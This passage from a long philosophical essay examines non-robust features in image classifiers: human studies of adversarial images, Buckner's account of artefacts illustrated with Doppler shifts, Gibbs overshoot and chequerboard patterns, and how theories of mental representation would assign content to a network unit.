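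Veerabadran and colleagues report an experiment with the same design and number of people, in which errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control. The effect is clear, but the alterations changed pixel values by 32 steps out of 255, four to eight times the usual limits, and people could see them. Without a time limit, people still made errors on 13.5% of the altered images of cats and dogs, compared with 8.9% for the control. Veerabadran's team concede that the alterations may have hidden parts of the animals, in which case some of the effect would not come from resemblance to the other category.

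The experiments in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* used images that were mostly stranger and asked people to guess the network's label. Dujmović and colleagues later calculated the average agreement:

| Images | What people chose between | Agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patterns | The network's label and a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Synthetic patterns | The network's first and second choices | 61.6% | 50% |
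| Coloured static | Eight images, for a given label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | The nine other digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with an altered corner | The network's label and a random one | 73.5% | 50% |
| Computer-rendered objects with altered surfaces | The network's label and a random one | 59.6% | 50% |

Zhou and Firestone emphasised the share of people who agreed with the network more often than chance, which was 98% in the first of these experiments. That measure shows that an effect exists but not how large it is. In their test with 48 labels and 48 images, a person had to match the network's choice on only two images to count as agreeing with it. Dujmović's team calculated that about 45% of blindfolded people would have counted as agreeing with the network.

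Their own experiments suggest that the agreement depends heavily on which images people see. For each of ten categories, they took the synthetic images that people found most and least like the category. Networks were equally confident about both. People choosing among four labels did much better than chance on the most similar images and worse than chance on the least similar. When the researchers generated new static images to fool two ImageNet networks, people performed at chance, and no image produced agreement reliably above chance.

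Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda. They suggested that human eyes may lack the acuity to pick up such faint changes. Dujmović and colleagues replied that acuity can't be the main explanation, because networks can also be fooled by changes in colour or pose that people see clearly but ignore. This reply is convincing for large changes, but it leaves open whether people would use the faint ones if they could see them.

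Most of these images are also not slightly altered photographs, so they are better evidence of whether people can make sense of what networks respond to than of whether people can perceive the small changes an adversary usually makes.

### A two-per-cent effect

The experiments by Veerabadran's team on pairs of photographs are more relevant, because the alterations were small and there was no time limit. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three main experiments:

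- People saw two versions of a photograph of a cat, for instance, one altered to look more like a cat to the networks and the other less. They chose the version the networks favoured 53% to 55% of the time.
- People saw a photograph of something else, altered toward "cat" in one version and with a mirror image of the same alteration in the other. They chose the version the networks favoured 55% to 57% of the time.
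- People saw one version altered toward "cat" and another toward "truck", and the question alternated between the two categories. They again chose the version the networks favoured 55% to 57% of the time.

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, averaged over alterations of different strengths. The last experiment is the most persuasive, because people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on the question they were asked. If they had just picked the sharper or less damaged picture, the question would have made no difference.

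In that experiment, people agreed with the networks 52% of the time when the alterations were smallest (2 steps). A network that the researchers had not used to make the alterations agreed 85.3% of the time. If people sometimes detected the difference and otherwise guessed, they detected it on about 4% of trials, since 0.5 + 0.04/2 = 0.52. The corresponding figure for the network is about 71%.

So an "imperceptible" alteration can still affect people, even though they would not notice it in ordinary viewing. The results also cast doubt on the idea that networks respond to a kind of information that human vision cannot use. Networks seem to differ from people largely in giving the faint signal far more weight, while people rely on the rest of the picture.

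How strongly people respond also depends on which network made the alteration. When people compared alterations from a vision transformer with those from a convolutional network, they chose the transformer's as more like the target category about 60% to 63% of the time. The transformer's alterations followed the edges in the photographs more closely, and people tended to choose whichever alteration had stronger edges. People are therefore probably responding at least partly to shape, which is familiar to them, even when the change in shape is very faint.

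### Why human sensitivity would not settle the question

Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistics of natural images. Even if people were as sensitive as networks, this would not prove that the statistics describe the scene, because both looked at the same image files and could be responding to the same artifacts. For example, people can see the blocks that heavy JPEG compression leaves in a photo, even though the blocks were not in the scene.

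Human agreement is still stronger evidence that a feature belongs to the scene than agreement from another network trained on ImageNet. People learn what cats look like largely by seeing cats directly, without demosaicing or compression. If ImageNet's cat pictures happened to share a compression setting, a network could learn to associate traces of that setting with cats, but most people would have no reason to. Nobody mistakes an altered omelette for a cat, but if the alteration makes it look slightly more cat-like to people, it is more likely to resemble something about cats, perhaps fur or the curve of an ear, than something about cameras.

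Researchers could strengthen this evidence by testing people on real dogs instead of photographs. They could first exaggerate a pattern that a network uses to tell whippets from greyhounds, as the 2023 study did with X-rays, to teach people to recognise it. If the training then helped people tell the two breeds apart in real life, the pattern could not be merely a trace of the camera. If it did not help, the pattern might still be in the coat but too fine for people to see.

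## Artefacts as a category between signal and noise

A pattern that people cannot learn to see on a real dog may still depend on the dog. In the earlier example, hairs too fine for the camera's sensor to resolve produced a ripple that repeated every three pixels. The coat has no bands of that width, so the ripple is not a property of the dog. But it appears reliably and helps to identify the breed, so it isn't noise either.

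Buckner proposes that some non-robust features are artefacts, which he defines as systematic, reproducible patterns that arise when an instrument or processing method interacts with the world. He thinks the debate over whether these features are noise or signal has neglected this category. An artefact can carry information about its source, but people easily misread it until they understand how it arises. They can then remove it or use it as evidence.

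### A horn, an edge and a chequerboard

The Doppler effect is his simplest example. A train's horn sounds higher as the train approaches and lower as it moves away. If the horn's frequency is f, the speed of sound is c and the train's speed is v, a person beside the track hears

f · c / (c − v) as the train approaches, and f · c / (c + v) as it recedes.

When a train moving at 30 metres per second passes a listener while sounding a 400-hertz horn, the pitch falls from about 439 hertz to about 368, roughly three semitones, if sound travels at 340 metres per second. The horn's note stays the same, though a naive listener might conclude that it had changed. A listener who knows the formulas can work out the train's speed from the two pitches, since 340 × (439 − 368) / (439 + 368) is about 30. Weather forecasters use Doppler shifts similarly to estimate how fast something is approaching.

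The Gibbs phenomenon is closer to what happens in a computer. A Fourier series represents a signal as a sum of smooth waves. Suppose a picture has broad stripes, alternately dark (brightness 100) and light (200), with each pair of stripes 1,000 pixels wide. The series for their brightness is

150 + (200/π) · [sin x + (sin 3x)/3 + (sin 5x)/5 + …],

where x runs from 0 to 2π across one pair of stripes. With only the first five waves, the sum overshoots the light stripe's true brightness and reaches 209.1, at a point 50 pixels from the edge. With 125 waves, it fits most of the stripe much better but still reaches 208.9, now 2 pixels from the edge. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the edge without making it much lower. Its height settles at about 8.95% of the jump, according to *Gibbs Phenomenon and Friedel Oscilations* (2026).

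The overshoot shows where the edge is but gives the wrong brightness next to it. It occurs in magnetic resonance imaging because the scanner measures the strengths of waves and software adds the waves up to make the picture. In scans of the spine, the resulting ripples can look like a fluid-filled cavity in the spinal cord.

As with the horn, someone who knows the theory can work out the true height of the jump from the overshoot. If the overshoot is 8.95 brightness steps, the jump must be 8.95 / 0.0895, or 100 steps. *Improved Fourier Reconstruction using Jump Information with Applications to MRI* (2016) describes a way to find the edge without using the overshoot, by estimating the jump's position and height from a differently weighted sum of the same waves. The error shrinks with the square of the number of waves, so doubling the number cuts the error to about a quarter.

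Buckner's third example is the faint chequerboard pattern that early image-generating neural networks often left in their output. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) traced it to deconvolution, a step these networks use to enlarge a small, coarse image. Each point in the small image contributes to a square of pixels in the larger one. If the squares are three pixels wide and start two pixels apart, the pixels along a row are covered alternately by one square and by two. The same happens down the columns, and the two counts multiply, so each pixel is covered by one, two or four squares.

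Training could adjust the weights to even this out, but it rarely does so completely. Odena's team tested their explanation by changing which layers used deconvolution. When the last two layers used it, patterns repeated every two pixels and every four. When only the last layer used it, the four-pixel pattern disappeared. When every layer instead enlarged the image by copying pixels and then applied an ordinary filter, there was no chequerboard. These differences were visible before training, while the weights were still random, so the training pictures can't have caused them.

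The chequerboards also carried information. They were strongest where a picture had unusual colours, and Buckner notes that they could indicate where the edges of objects tend to be.

### Sorting features in three steps

Buckner suggests classifying the features that networks learn in three steps. The first separates features that predict reliably from those that don't, which researchers already do by testing on held-out data. The second separates predictive features that people can understand from those they can't. Among the features that people can't understand, the third separates artefacts from patterns inherent in the data that only non-human processing can detect. He would treat the artefacts with more suspicion until researchers have a theory of where they come from and ways to reduce their effects.

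The table shows these steps applied to examples from earlier sections, on the assumption that the last three patterns are faint enough for an adversary to reverse.

| Pattern | Predictive? | Intelligible? | Robust? | Result of the third step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A speckle that is common by chance in the training images of frogs | No | – | – | – |
| The outline of a dog | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
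| A four-step difference in average brightness | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Bands of hair too faint for people to see | Yes | No | No | Inherent pattern |
| A halo from one camera brand's sharpening | Yes | No | No | Artefact, but also present in the data |
| A ripple from hairs too fine for the sensor | Yes | No | No | Artefact, but dependent on the coat |

Average brightness is a problem for the second step because Buckner, like Ilyas and colleagues, treats brittle features as unintelligible. Testing intelligibility and robustness separately would solve this.

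People are also an imperfect standard for the second step, since Buckner's own list of artefacts includes perceptual illusions. According to *Review of Cameron J Buckner’s From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Buckner argues in his later book that sceptics often dismiss deep learning for supposed mistakes while exaggerating how well people do on the same tests.

The third step is harder to repair. The sharpening halo is inherent in the files, since anyone with the right software could measure it, but not in the scenes. It therefore counts as an "inherent data pattern" only if "data" means the files.

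Buckner also applies the label "artefact" to Goh's containments, which mix a robust, useful signal with fragile noise, because a more reliable feature could always replace them. That may be a good reason to avoid containments, but it has nothing to do with how an instrument interacts with the world, so "artefact" here seems to mean little more than "unwanted".

### What would not be an artefact?

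Taken literally, Buckner's definition covers far too much. An accurate photograph of a whippet's ear and the image on a person's retina are both systematic, reproducible patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world. Buckner sees this difficulty, and in an earlier draft he recalls Immanuel Kant's worry that the way the mind processes things might shape everything people perceive. He also says that the extra colours some birds see are real patterns in the plumage, although those colours depend on the birds' eyes.

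The definition also fits some standard examples poorly. An accurate microphone beside the track would record the approaching horn at 439 hertz, because that is the frequency of the sound at that spot. The microphone adds no error, and the mistake is to assume that the horn itself has the same frequency. The philosopher Crease, in *Avoiding artefacts*, mentions a case of faulty equipment, in which a clock seems to show neutrinos travelling faster than light because of a loose connection to a GPS receiver. The connection would cause the same error whatever the neutrinos did, so it is hard to call the error an interaction with them.

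The shape of a pattern is not enough to tell whether it is an artefact either. *Gibbs Phenomenon and Friedel Oscilations* compares the overshoot with ripples in the density of electrons around an impurity in a metal. Both kinds of ripple arise because waves beyond a certain limit are missing. But the ripples in electron density are real, and a better calculation would not remove them.

Another option is to define artefacts as patterns that processing introduces and nobody wants. The label then depends on the user's purpose, as Buckner shows with an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Suppose an analyst reconstructs the recording from a limited number of waves. If she wants the heart rate, the overshoots may help, because they make sudden changes in voltage stand out. If she wants the voltage itself, to calibrate a pacemaker, they could lead to a serious error.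 A sudden rise of 1 millivolt might look like 1.09. (A real heartbeat rises steeply but does not jump, so including enough waves would remove most of this error.)

Buckner's draft gives the example of lens flares in J.J. Abrams's first *Star Trek* film, where one fan counted 721. Abrams wanted them there, so under this definition they are not artefacts, even though a viewer could mistake one for a phaser beam.

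These cases combine the question of what causes an artefact with the question of whether to remove it. Whether the analyst wants the heart rate or the voltage, the overshoot occurs because the sum leaves out the shorter waves. Her purpose affects only how useful the overshoot is. A theory of where artefacts come from could therefore be objective even if the decision to remove one is not.

### Deviant causes and mistaken conclusions

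The philosopher Carl Craver and the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen include both questions in their definition of an artefact in *Experimental Artifacts*. *One researcher’s artifact is another’s result*, an article from Washington University in St. Louis, describes how the paper began. Dan-Cohen was observing a synthetic biology laboratory at Princeton when a reviewer dismissed the laboratory's main result as an artefact. The researchers replied that the reviewer had misunderstood what an artefact was. Dan-Cohen looked for a standard definition in the philosophy of science and could not find one.

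Their definition has a causal part and a pragmatic part. The causal part is that an artefact involves a deviant causal process, one that disrupts the regular relationship between what researchers observe and what they want to learn about. The pragmatic part is that what they want to learn determines which causal process is the right one. For example, kidney stones make an ultrasound image sparkle. An anatomist would treat the sparkles as artefacts because nothing in the kidney sparkles, but a doctor looking for stones would treat them as a finding because they show that something is scattering the sound in a distinctive way.

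The ripple from the fine hairs is similar. It would mislead a biologist trying to measure the spacing of the hairs, but it would be a reliable sign of the breed for a racetrack that always photographs its dogs with the same camera from the same distance.

The causal part of this definition improves on Buckner's, because it explains why an accurate photograph is not an artefact. This part is easy to apply to cameras, since their designers intend light from one point in the scene to reach one point on the sensor. A lens flare is deviant because the light has bounced between the surfaces of the lens and landed elsewhere. Deviance is harder to identify inside a trained network, because nobody specifies what its internal features should respond to. Training only requires that the final scores fit the labels.

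Every inference from data relies on background assumptions about how the data arose. Feest (2022), in *Data quality, experimental artifacts, and the reactivity of the psychological subject matter*, defines an artefact as a conclusion that researchers reach because they don't realise that one of these assumptions is false. For example, biochemists once believed that they had discovered a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They assumed that the structure they saw under the microscope had been there before they prepared the samples, but the preparation had created it.

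On this account, the same pattern can lead to both a sound conclusion and an artefact. "This coat has bands three pixels apart" is an artefact because it relies on the assumption that the sensor can resolve the hairs. "This coat probably belongs to a whippet" may be sound if the camera and distance match those in the training photographs. The horn and the overshoot, too, each mislead only someone who makes a particular assumption.

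If Feest is right, Buckner's third step cannot sort features on their own, because the same feature could fall on either side. It would have to sort pairs, each made up of a feature and a conclusion people draw from it. That is less convenient, but it removes the awkward entries in the last rows of the table. The halo supports conclusions about the camera but not about the coat. Researchers still need to know what causes a pattern to find out which assumptions are safe.

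Successful prediction cannot replace this knowledge, as the sharpening halo showed. WashU's *Experimental Artifacts and Scientific Realism*, an abstract for a philosophy talk, argues more generally that avoiding artefacts must mean more than fitting the observations, because the aim is contact with reality.

### Artefacts of the camera and artefacts of the network

A camera artefact is in the image file before any network receives it. In the earlier notation f(C(s)), lens flares, halos and the ripple from fine hairs all arise in C, the imaging chain. A network artefact would arise in f, as the network processes the pixels.

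Buckner's theory is about f, and the lens flares and the horn are only analogies. He thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that the signals in a network's late stages contain predictive artefacts, much as a Fourier sum contains an overshoot.

Such an artefact could predict the label only if something in the photographs triggered it. The overshoot appears only next to edges, so it marks them. Similarly, a network's layers might turn something ordinary, such as the outline of an ear, into an odd internal signal. A tiny change to the pixels might then produce the same signal with no ear in the picture. If so, the photographs would contain a familiar cue, and the fragility would come from the network's processing.

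This is compatible with the relabelling experiment. Suppose the small alterations produced the "ear" signal in the first network, and a second network of similar design processed the images in a similar way. The second network could learn to associate the signal with the new label. A real ear in an ordinary photograph would later produce the same signal, and the network would give the correct answer even if the alterations resembled nothing in the photographs.

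The experiment also worked when the two networks had different designs, which counts against an artefact of one design. But Ilyas's team compared only convolutional networks, which could share an artefact of convolution. Attacks developed on convolutional networks also fool classifiers that use hand-designed summaries of edges, which is weak evidence against such an artefact.

Odena and colleagues identified a possible source of such artefacts. Calculating how much each pixel affects a classifier's output involves running the network's calculations backwards, which for a convolutional layer amounts to deconvolution. If the first layer examines windows three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, some pixels fall within four windows and others within only one. The network may therefore be several times as sensitive to one pixel as to its neighbour only because of how the windows overlap.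 The team suggested that this might make adversarial examples worse but did not test the idea.

This uneven sensitivity could explain why a network is easy to fool, but not why a new network trained on the altered images learns to recognise frogs, unless the uneven grid also affects how networks respond to real frogs.

Researchers could test this with two designs that differ only in how evenly the windows overlap. They would make a fixed-target training set with each design, then train new networks of both designs on both sets. If networks learned only from the set made with their own design, the useful signal would depend on the overlap. If both designs learned equally well from both sets, the overlap could not be the explanation. A mixed result would be harder to interpret, since one design might miss a real pattern in the photographs.

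Craver observes in *To Better Twist the Lion's Tail* that scientific tools tend to be modular, so researchers can usually swap one part without changing how the others work. But training adjusts all of a network's weights together, so a new first layer can change what every later layer learns. Odena's team avoided this problem because their chequerboards appeared before training. A feature that predicts "frog" normally appears only after training, so researchers would have to train each design many times to separate the design's effect from ordinary variation between runs.

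### Does this need a theory of its own?

Existing fields supply most of the theory of camera artefacts. Optics explains lens flares and what happens when a sensor is too coarse to resolve fine hair. Image forensics explains the marks that demosaicing and JPEG compression leave, often precisely enough to calculate them in advance. The experiments with recompressed pictures and matched pairs of photographs tested whether networks rely on such traces and required no new concept of an artefact.

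Research on spurious correlations addresses a different part of the problem, which is why a trace occurs more often with one label than another. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists spurious correlations, distribution shift and hidden data leakage among the weaknesses of deep networks. The usual test is to break the correlation and see whether accuracy falls. This test works equally well for a sharpening halo and for graffiti on freight cars, so it cannot distinguish an artefact from a real property of the scene.

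That leaves artefacts of the network, where Buckner's case for a new theory is strongest. He wants to know which designs, settings and training data produce which kinds of feature, so that researchers can predict an artefact before they see it, as they now can with chequerboards. Some later work provides parts of such a theory. Crawford's team can identify attacks that exploit quirks of a single network, but not artefacts that all networks of one design share. Work on superposition comes closer to the theory Buckner wants, because it predicts a network's vulnerabilities from the way the network stores features, but its predictions were poor for the more accurate image classifiers.

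Craver writes that the philosophy of science has not yet produced anything like a general account of experimentation, so researchers may have no general theory to borrow. They may not need one, since Odena's team explained and removed the chequerboards with some arithmetic about overlapping squares. Non-robust features may need many small explanations of this kind, one for each processing step.

Scientists may also sometimes manage without a theory. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) argues that they can use a network's opaque output to suggest hypotheses, in what philosophers call the context of discovery. For example, a network's success with the ripple might lead a biologist to compare whippet and greyhound hair under a microscope. The biologist would then rely on what the microscope showed, so it would matter little whether the ripple was an artefact.

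Buckner similarly suggests that researchers could judge features people may never understand by other standards of good explanation, such as precision, fit with existing theory and insensitivity to background conditions. The ripple does poorly on insensitivity to background conditions, because its width can change when the photographer steps closer.

Neither approach helps much when a classifier labels a million photographs and nobody checks the labels against the actual dogs. Its users need to know in advance when a feature will mislead them. For the ripple, they need to know the spacing of the hairs, the resolution of the sensor and the distance to the dog.

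## What a network represents when it relies on such features

A biologist who took the ripple for bands of hair would be mistaken. Whether the network that relies on it is also mistaken depends on what its internal states represent. In *Mental Representation*, Martínez (2025) describes representations as entities inside a human, animal or artificial system that stand for other things, often outside that system. A state's content is what it represents, and this determines when the state is correct or mistaken.

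Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that philosophers have long distinguished representing something from merely correlating with it. Engineers use "representation" more loosely, for any internal encoding of data that a model can use. A network can represent something wrongly only in the philosophers' sense.

### One unit and its candidate contents

Suppose a network sorts photographs into dogs and cats. One unit in a middle layer becomes active when brightness alternates faintly between neighbouring pixels, and its activity raises the score for "dog". An adversary can switch the unit on or off by changing the photograph in a way that nobody would notice.

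Suppose also that the pattern comes from the coat. In a test set of 1,000 dogs and 1,000 cats, 800 of the dogs but only 200 of the cats have coats with a certain fine structure. The unit is active for 90% of the pictures with such a coat and 10% of the others, which comes to 740 dogs and 260 cats. It has at least five candidate contents:

| Candidate content | How often the condition holds when the unit is active |
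|---|---|
| The pixels alternate in this way | 100% |
| The coat has this fine structure | 90% |
| The animal is a dog | 74% |
| The animal is a dog, or someone has altered the picture | 74%, since nobody has altered these pictures |
| Nothing at all | – |

The online post *What the hell is a representation anyway* distinguishes a representation's vehicle, the thing inside the network that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. It discusses whether a vision model represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things. A unit in the middle of the network and the final score for "dog" are different vehicles, so the unit may represent fluffy-looking things while the score represents dogs.

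One old problem in choosing among the candidates for what a network represents is the problem of distal content. Landau and Keren explain it with the example of a dog that causes a brain state through reflected light and an image on the retina. It is unclear why the state should represent the dog rather than the light or the retinal image. In a classifier, every step of the imaging chain adds another candidate.

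The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised the disjunction problem. If a badly lit horse produces the same internal state as a dog, that state might misrepresent the horse as a dog, or it might correctly represent "dog or badly lit horse". Similarly, if an adversarially altered picture produces the same state in a network as a dog does, the state might correctly represent "dog or altered picture".

Comparing networks doesn't solve either problem. Landau and Keren criticise the hypothesis that large models come to resemble one another because they all approximate a single underlying reality. The evidence for it comes from measuring whether two models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Two classifiers could agree perfectly on that measure if both grouped pictures by compression setting.

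### Information alone leaves no room for error

In Fred Dretske's information-based theory of 1981, a state carries the information that a dog is present only if it makes certain that one is. By this standard, the unit carries information about the pixels but not about anything in the scene.

Many researchers instead accept correlation as enough for representation. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, suggest that whether a hidden unit means "whiskers" depends on how reliably it correlates with the English concept. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, treat correlation as the least restrictive of three standards for representation. By that standard, a brain cell that responds to edges simultaneously represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of surface texture. The unit would likewise represent the pixels, the coat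 and the dog.

Baker and colleagues also describe a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image. At first she reaches left for things on her right, seemingly because her visual system misrepresents where they are. But flipping an image loses no information, so her visual states carry as much information about location as anyone else's. A theory based on correlation alone therefore can't count those states as mistaken.

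Dretske's remedy was to add the notion of function. In Feser's (2010) example, a faulty doorbell's ring still means, in one sense, that someone has pushed the button, because the doorbell's function is to indicate that. People give the doorbell its function, but Dretske thought biology and learning could supply functions too. In Stich's summary, conditioning can make an internal state cause a movement because the state indicates some condition, and indicating that condition then becomes the state's function.

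Training does something similar when it strengthens the connection from the unit to "dog". The unit's activity was a useful indicator, but it indicated the pixel pattern, the coat and the dog together. Dretske met the same difficulty with marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere the magnets steer them down into the oxygen-poor water they need. Someone with a bar magnet can steer them up to the surface, where the oxygen kills them. One can say either that the magnets misrepresent the direction of safe water or that they correctly represent the direction of the local magnetic field.

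### Training as the selector

For Ruth Millikan, what a state represents depends on how the rest of the system uses it. *Teleosemantics*, a book chapter, illustrates her approach with monkeys that run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm and look up when they hear an eagle alarm. The monkeys that hear a call are its consumers, and the call represents the circumstance in which their response would help them survive.

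Theories of this kind usually derive functions from natural selection, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that a similar process may also supply them. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) extends the approach to AI systems. Training is a reasonable candidate for such a process. It adjusts one set of weights instead of choosing among competing networks, but the final weights are there because of their past effects on the loss.

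The later layers consume the unit's activity and respond by raising the score for "dog". In training, this response lowered the loss when the picture showed a dog, so the simplest application of Millikan's theory gives the unit the content "dog", wherever the pattern came from. DeLancey explains in *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* that the conditions that fix content need not be the statistically normal ones. An adversary who flooded the web with altered cat pictures could make the unit wrong most of the time without changing what it represents.

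Karen Neander ties content more closely to what a component can discriminate. Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, describes Neander's main case, a group of cells in a toad's brain that makes the toad snap at prey. The cells respond to moving, wormlike things whether or not they are edible, and ignore food that doesn't look that way. Neander concludes that they represent a moving wormlike stimulus and not toad food. By the same reasoning, the unit represents a finely textured surface, because it can't distinguish a dog from a cat with the right coat. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, observes that Neander has to add a special principle to make such contents about the scene instead of the retina.

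Some of a network's responses may have no function. Nakkiran's attacks exploited weaknesses that were specific to one network and unrelated to predictive patterns. If a combination of units becomes active only for arrangements of pixels that no training picture contained, it never helped to lower the loss. Its activity is then a by-product, like the thumping of a heart, and represents nothing.

On these theories, a unit's content depends on its history, so nobody can determine it from the weights alone. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact copy of a person. Similarly, a power surge might happen to write a trained network's weights onto a blank disk. The copy would have the same accuracy and the same adversarial examples as the original, but its units would have no functions. Shea accepts this for simple systems and adds that content would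 soon develop as the copy learned from feedback. A network with frozen weights would not learn this way, though people could give it a function by using it for a task.

### The correlation that explains success

Shea's own theory combines information with function. A system's task function is, roughly, an outcome that it produces in a range of circumstances and that either a designer intended or learning, evolution or the system's own survival has favoured. An internal state represents the condition whose correlation with that state most directly explains how the system achieves the outcome.

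His toy example is a robot that drives along a workbench to a power source. One of the robot's internal states correlates with its position. If light falls on the bench from one side, the state also correlates with brightness. But brightness helps explain the robot's success only because it varies with position, so the state represents position.

Shea also offers a rough test, in which we imagine strengthening one correlation at a time and see which change helps most. If the network answers "dog" whenever the unit is active and "cat" otherwise, it correctly classifies 740 dogs and 740 cats.

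| Correlation made perfect | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Between the unit and the pixel pattern | 74%, because it is already perfect |
| Between the unit and fine fur | 80% |
| Between the unit and dogs | 100% |

The test favours "dog" for a network that relies on this unit alone. Real networks have many units, however, and saying they all represent "dog" would hide how the network works. Shea discusses this problem using ALCOVE, a small network that sorts objects into two boxes. Each unit in its middle layer correlates with certain visual features, one particular object, and that object's category. The test doesn't settle whether the unit represents the object or the category. Shea chooses the object, because the network's success is easier to understand if each layer has a different role. By the same reasoning, the unit here represents "fine fur" and the output represents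 "dog".

Egan objects that this choice reflects the theorist's preferences. The cell that triggers a frog's tongue correlates equally objectively with flies, small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects. She considers it pragmatic to prefer the correlation that gives the simplest explanation, and would talk about content only as a convenient gloss on the correlations. Hacohen (2024) argues more generally that naturalistic theories can't single out one content without subjective considerations.

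The objection is hard to answer when the candidates almost always occur together, and Shea himself leaves it indeterminate whether the frog represents flies or nutritious flying objects. The objection is weaker for the unit, because making the unit track fur more closely would gain six percentage points, while making it track the pixel pattern more closely would gain nothing. This difference depends on the task, which people chose, but not on what anyone finds easy to explain.

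### Burge's demand for constancy

Tyler Burge thinks that theories based on information and function count too many states as representations. As Shea describes Burge's view, a perceptual representation requires constancy: the same state must arise from many different sensory inputs when the thing perceived stays the same. A state without constancy only registers information. Burge also denies that anyone needs to explain correctness in simpler terms, since perceptual psychology already uses it successfully.

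The unit does badly by this standard. If bands in the coat repeat every three pixels when the camera is two metres away, they repeat every two pixels at three metres. A unit tuned to three-pixel bands then stops responding, although the coat is the same. To show constancy, it would have to combine the spacing of the bands with some clue to distance, such as the size of the dog's head.

The output shows more constancy, because a good classifier gives the same label to dogs that are near or far, in sun or shade. For Burge, this would be enough only if the state also had genuine conditions of correctness. The output's sensitivity to tiny alterations counts against it, but perhaps not decisively, since human constancy has limits too. People normally see the colours of surfaces, even though a white shirt can look blue under stage lighting.

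### When the pattern does not come from the coat

So far the pattern has been a property of the scene. Now suppose it is a halo left by one brand of camera, which people used more often for dogs, or the texture of mown grass, which happens to appear behind more of the dogs than the cats. The theories then give the unit these contents:

| Theory | Pattern from fine fur | Pattern from the camera | Pattern from the grass |
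|---|---|---|---|
| Information alone | Pixels, fur and dog | Pixels, camera and dog | Pixels, grass and dog |
| Millikan | Dog | Dog | Dog |
| Neander | Finely textured surface | Halo, or the processing that caused it | Grassy texture |
| Shea | Fine fur | Camera brand, or dog | Grass, or dog |
| Burge | Nothing without constancy | Nothing | Nothing without constancy |

Shea doesn't require a state's content to be among its causes. He imagines a predator whose internal state responds to patches of light on the ground, where prey tends to land a moment later. The state can represent the prey's location although the prey didn't cause it. Similarly, a unit that responds to a camera could represent "dog" if it were the network's only guide. In a network with many units, "camera brand" better describes what the unit represents, because later layers can combine its response with other evidence.

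"This picture came from that brand of camera" is an unusual kind of content because it is about the camera, which is in neither the scene nor the pixel array. The claim can be false even when the picture has the halo typical of that brand, since someone may have added the halo with editing software. So a unit that responds to an imaging trace might still represent something beyond the pixels.

Shea adds a condition that many dataset regularities would fail: a correlation counts only within a region where it holds for a single reason. Long lenses go with football because players are far away, which is also true of pictures outside the training set. If dogs go with one camera brand only because a few prolific contributors owned it, that reason applies only within the dataset. A unit that responds to the brand can still help the network classify pictures from that dataset, but it is doubtful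 that the unit tracks dogs anywhere else.

The ripple from hairs too fine for the sensor also raises the question of whether a state could be wrong every time. Mendelovici (2012) argues in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* that it could. Perhaps objects have no colours, and people's colour experiences are all mistaken in the same way. Theories such as Dretske's and Millikan's have trouble allowing for this, because they tie content to what a state tracks when things go well.

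If a unit represented "bands three pixels wide on the coat", it would be consistently wrong about whippets. On Shea's theory, the unit represents the kind of coat that produces the ripple, so it is usually right. That seems to describe a classifier better, since the classifier's success doesn't depend on how wide the bands are.

### Do fragile features show that networks represent only pixels?

Adversarial examples suggest an argument for proximal content:

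1. A standard network's labels depend on non-robust features.
2. An adversary can reverse those features without changing anything in the scene.
3. If a state can change while the scene stays the same, it doesn't represent the scene.
4. The network's states therefore represent only patterns in the pixels.

The experiments support the claims about networks and adversaries, but they don't rescue the general principle that a state cannot represent a scene if it can change while the scene stays the same. That principle is false, because a state that represents a scene must be able to misrepresent it, and so must be able to change when the scene does not. Prism glasses, for example, change a person's visual states without moving anything in the room. If the principle were true, her visual states would never have represented the room.

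Animals also rely on fragile cues to distant things. Shea describes a rainforest frog that lays its eggs in small pools of water, nearly all of which are inside pitcher plants. It finds the pools by the plants' look and smell. Spawning would succeed just as well in a pool outside a pitcher plant, so Shea concludes that the frog represents water. Someone could fool the frog by draining a plant, but the frog would still represent water, using the plant as an unreliable cue.

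Selection or training may even favour a fragile cue. If missing a predator is much more harmful than fleeing from a shadow, evolution will favour an animal that often flees when no predator is there. In Shea's view, such an animal often misrepresents its surroundings even though it is working as evolution shaped it to. A classifier is in a similar position when it responds to a faint pattern because doing so raises its average accuracy.

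Networks can also combine fragile features with robust ones. A score for "dog" may depend on ears, muzzles and the outline of the body as well as on the alternating pixels. These patterns look nothing alike, but they are connected because dogs produce them. Dretske considered whether having several routes to one state could make that state represent the distal cause, here the dog, rather than the proximal patterns in the image. However, the state might still represent the whole list of proximal patterns, joined by "or".

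Learning helps settle whether an animal's internal state represents a thing or a list of cues to it, because an animal that can keep learning new cues to the same thing has no fixed list. A classifier can learn new cues during training but not after its weights are frozen. A theory based on how the classifier's "dog" score developed can therefore give the score the content "dog", while a theory based only on the finished network gives less reason to prefer "dog" to a very long list of pixel patterns.

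A better argument for limited content is that the training loss depends on the label attached to a picture of a dog, not on the dog itself. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World* makes a related argument about language models. It concludes that pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them toward human beliefs expressed in text and annotations. By analogy, an image classifier's output might represent "people would label this picture a dog".

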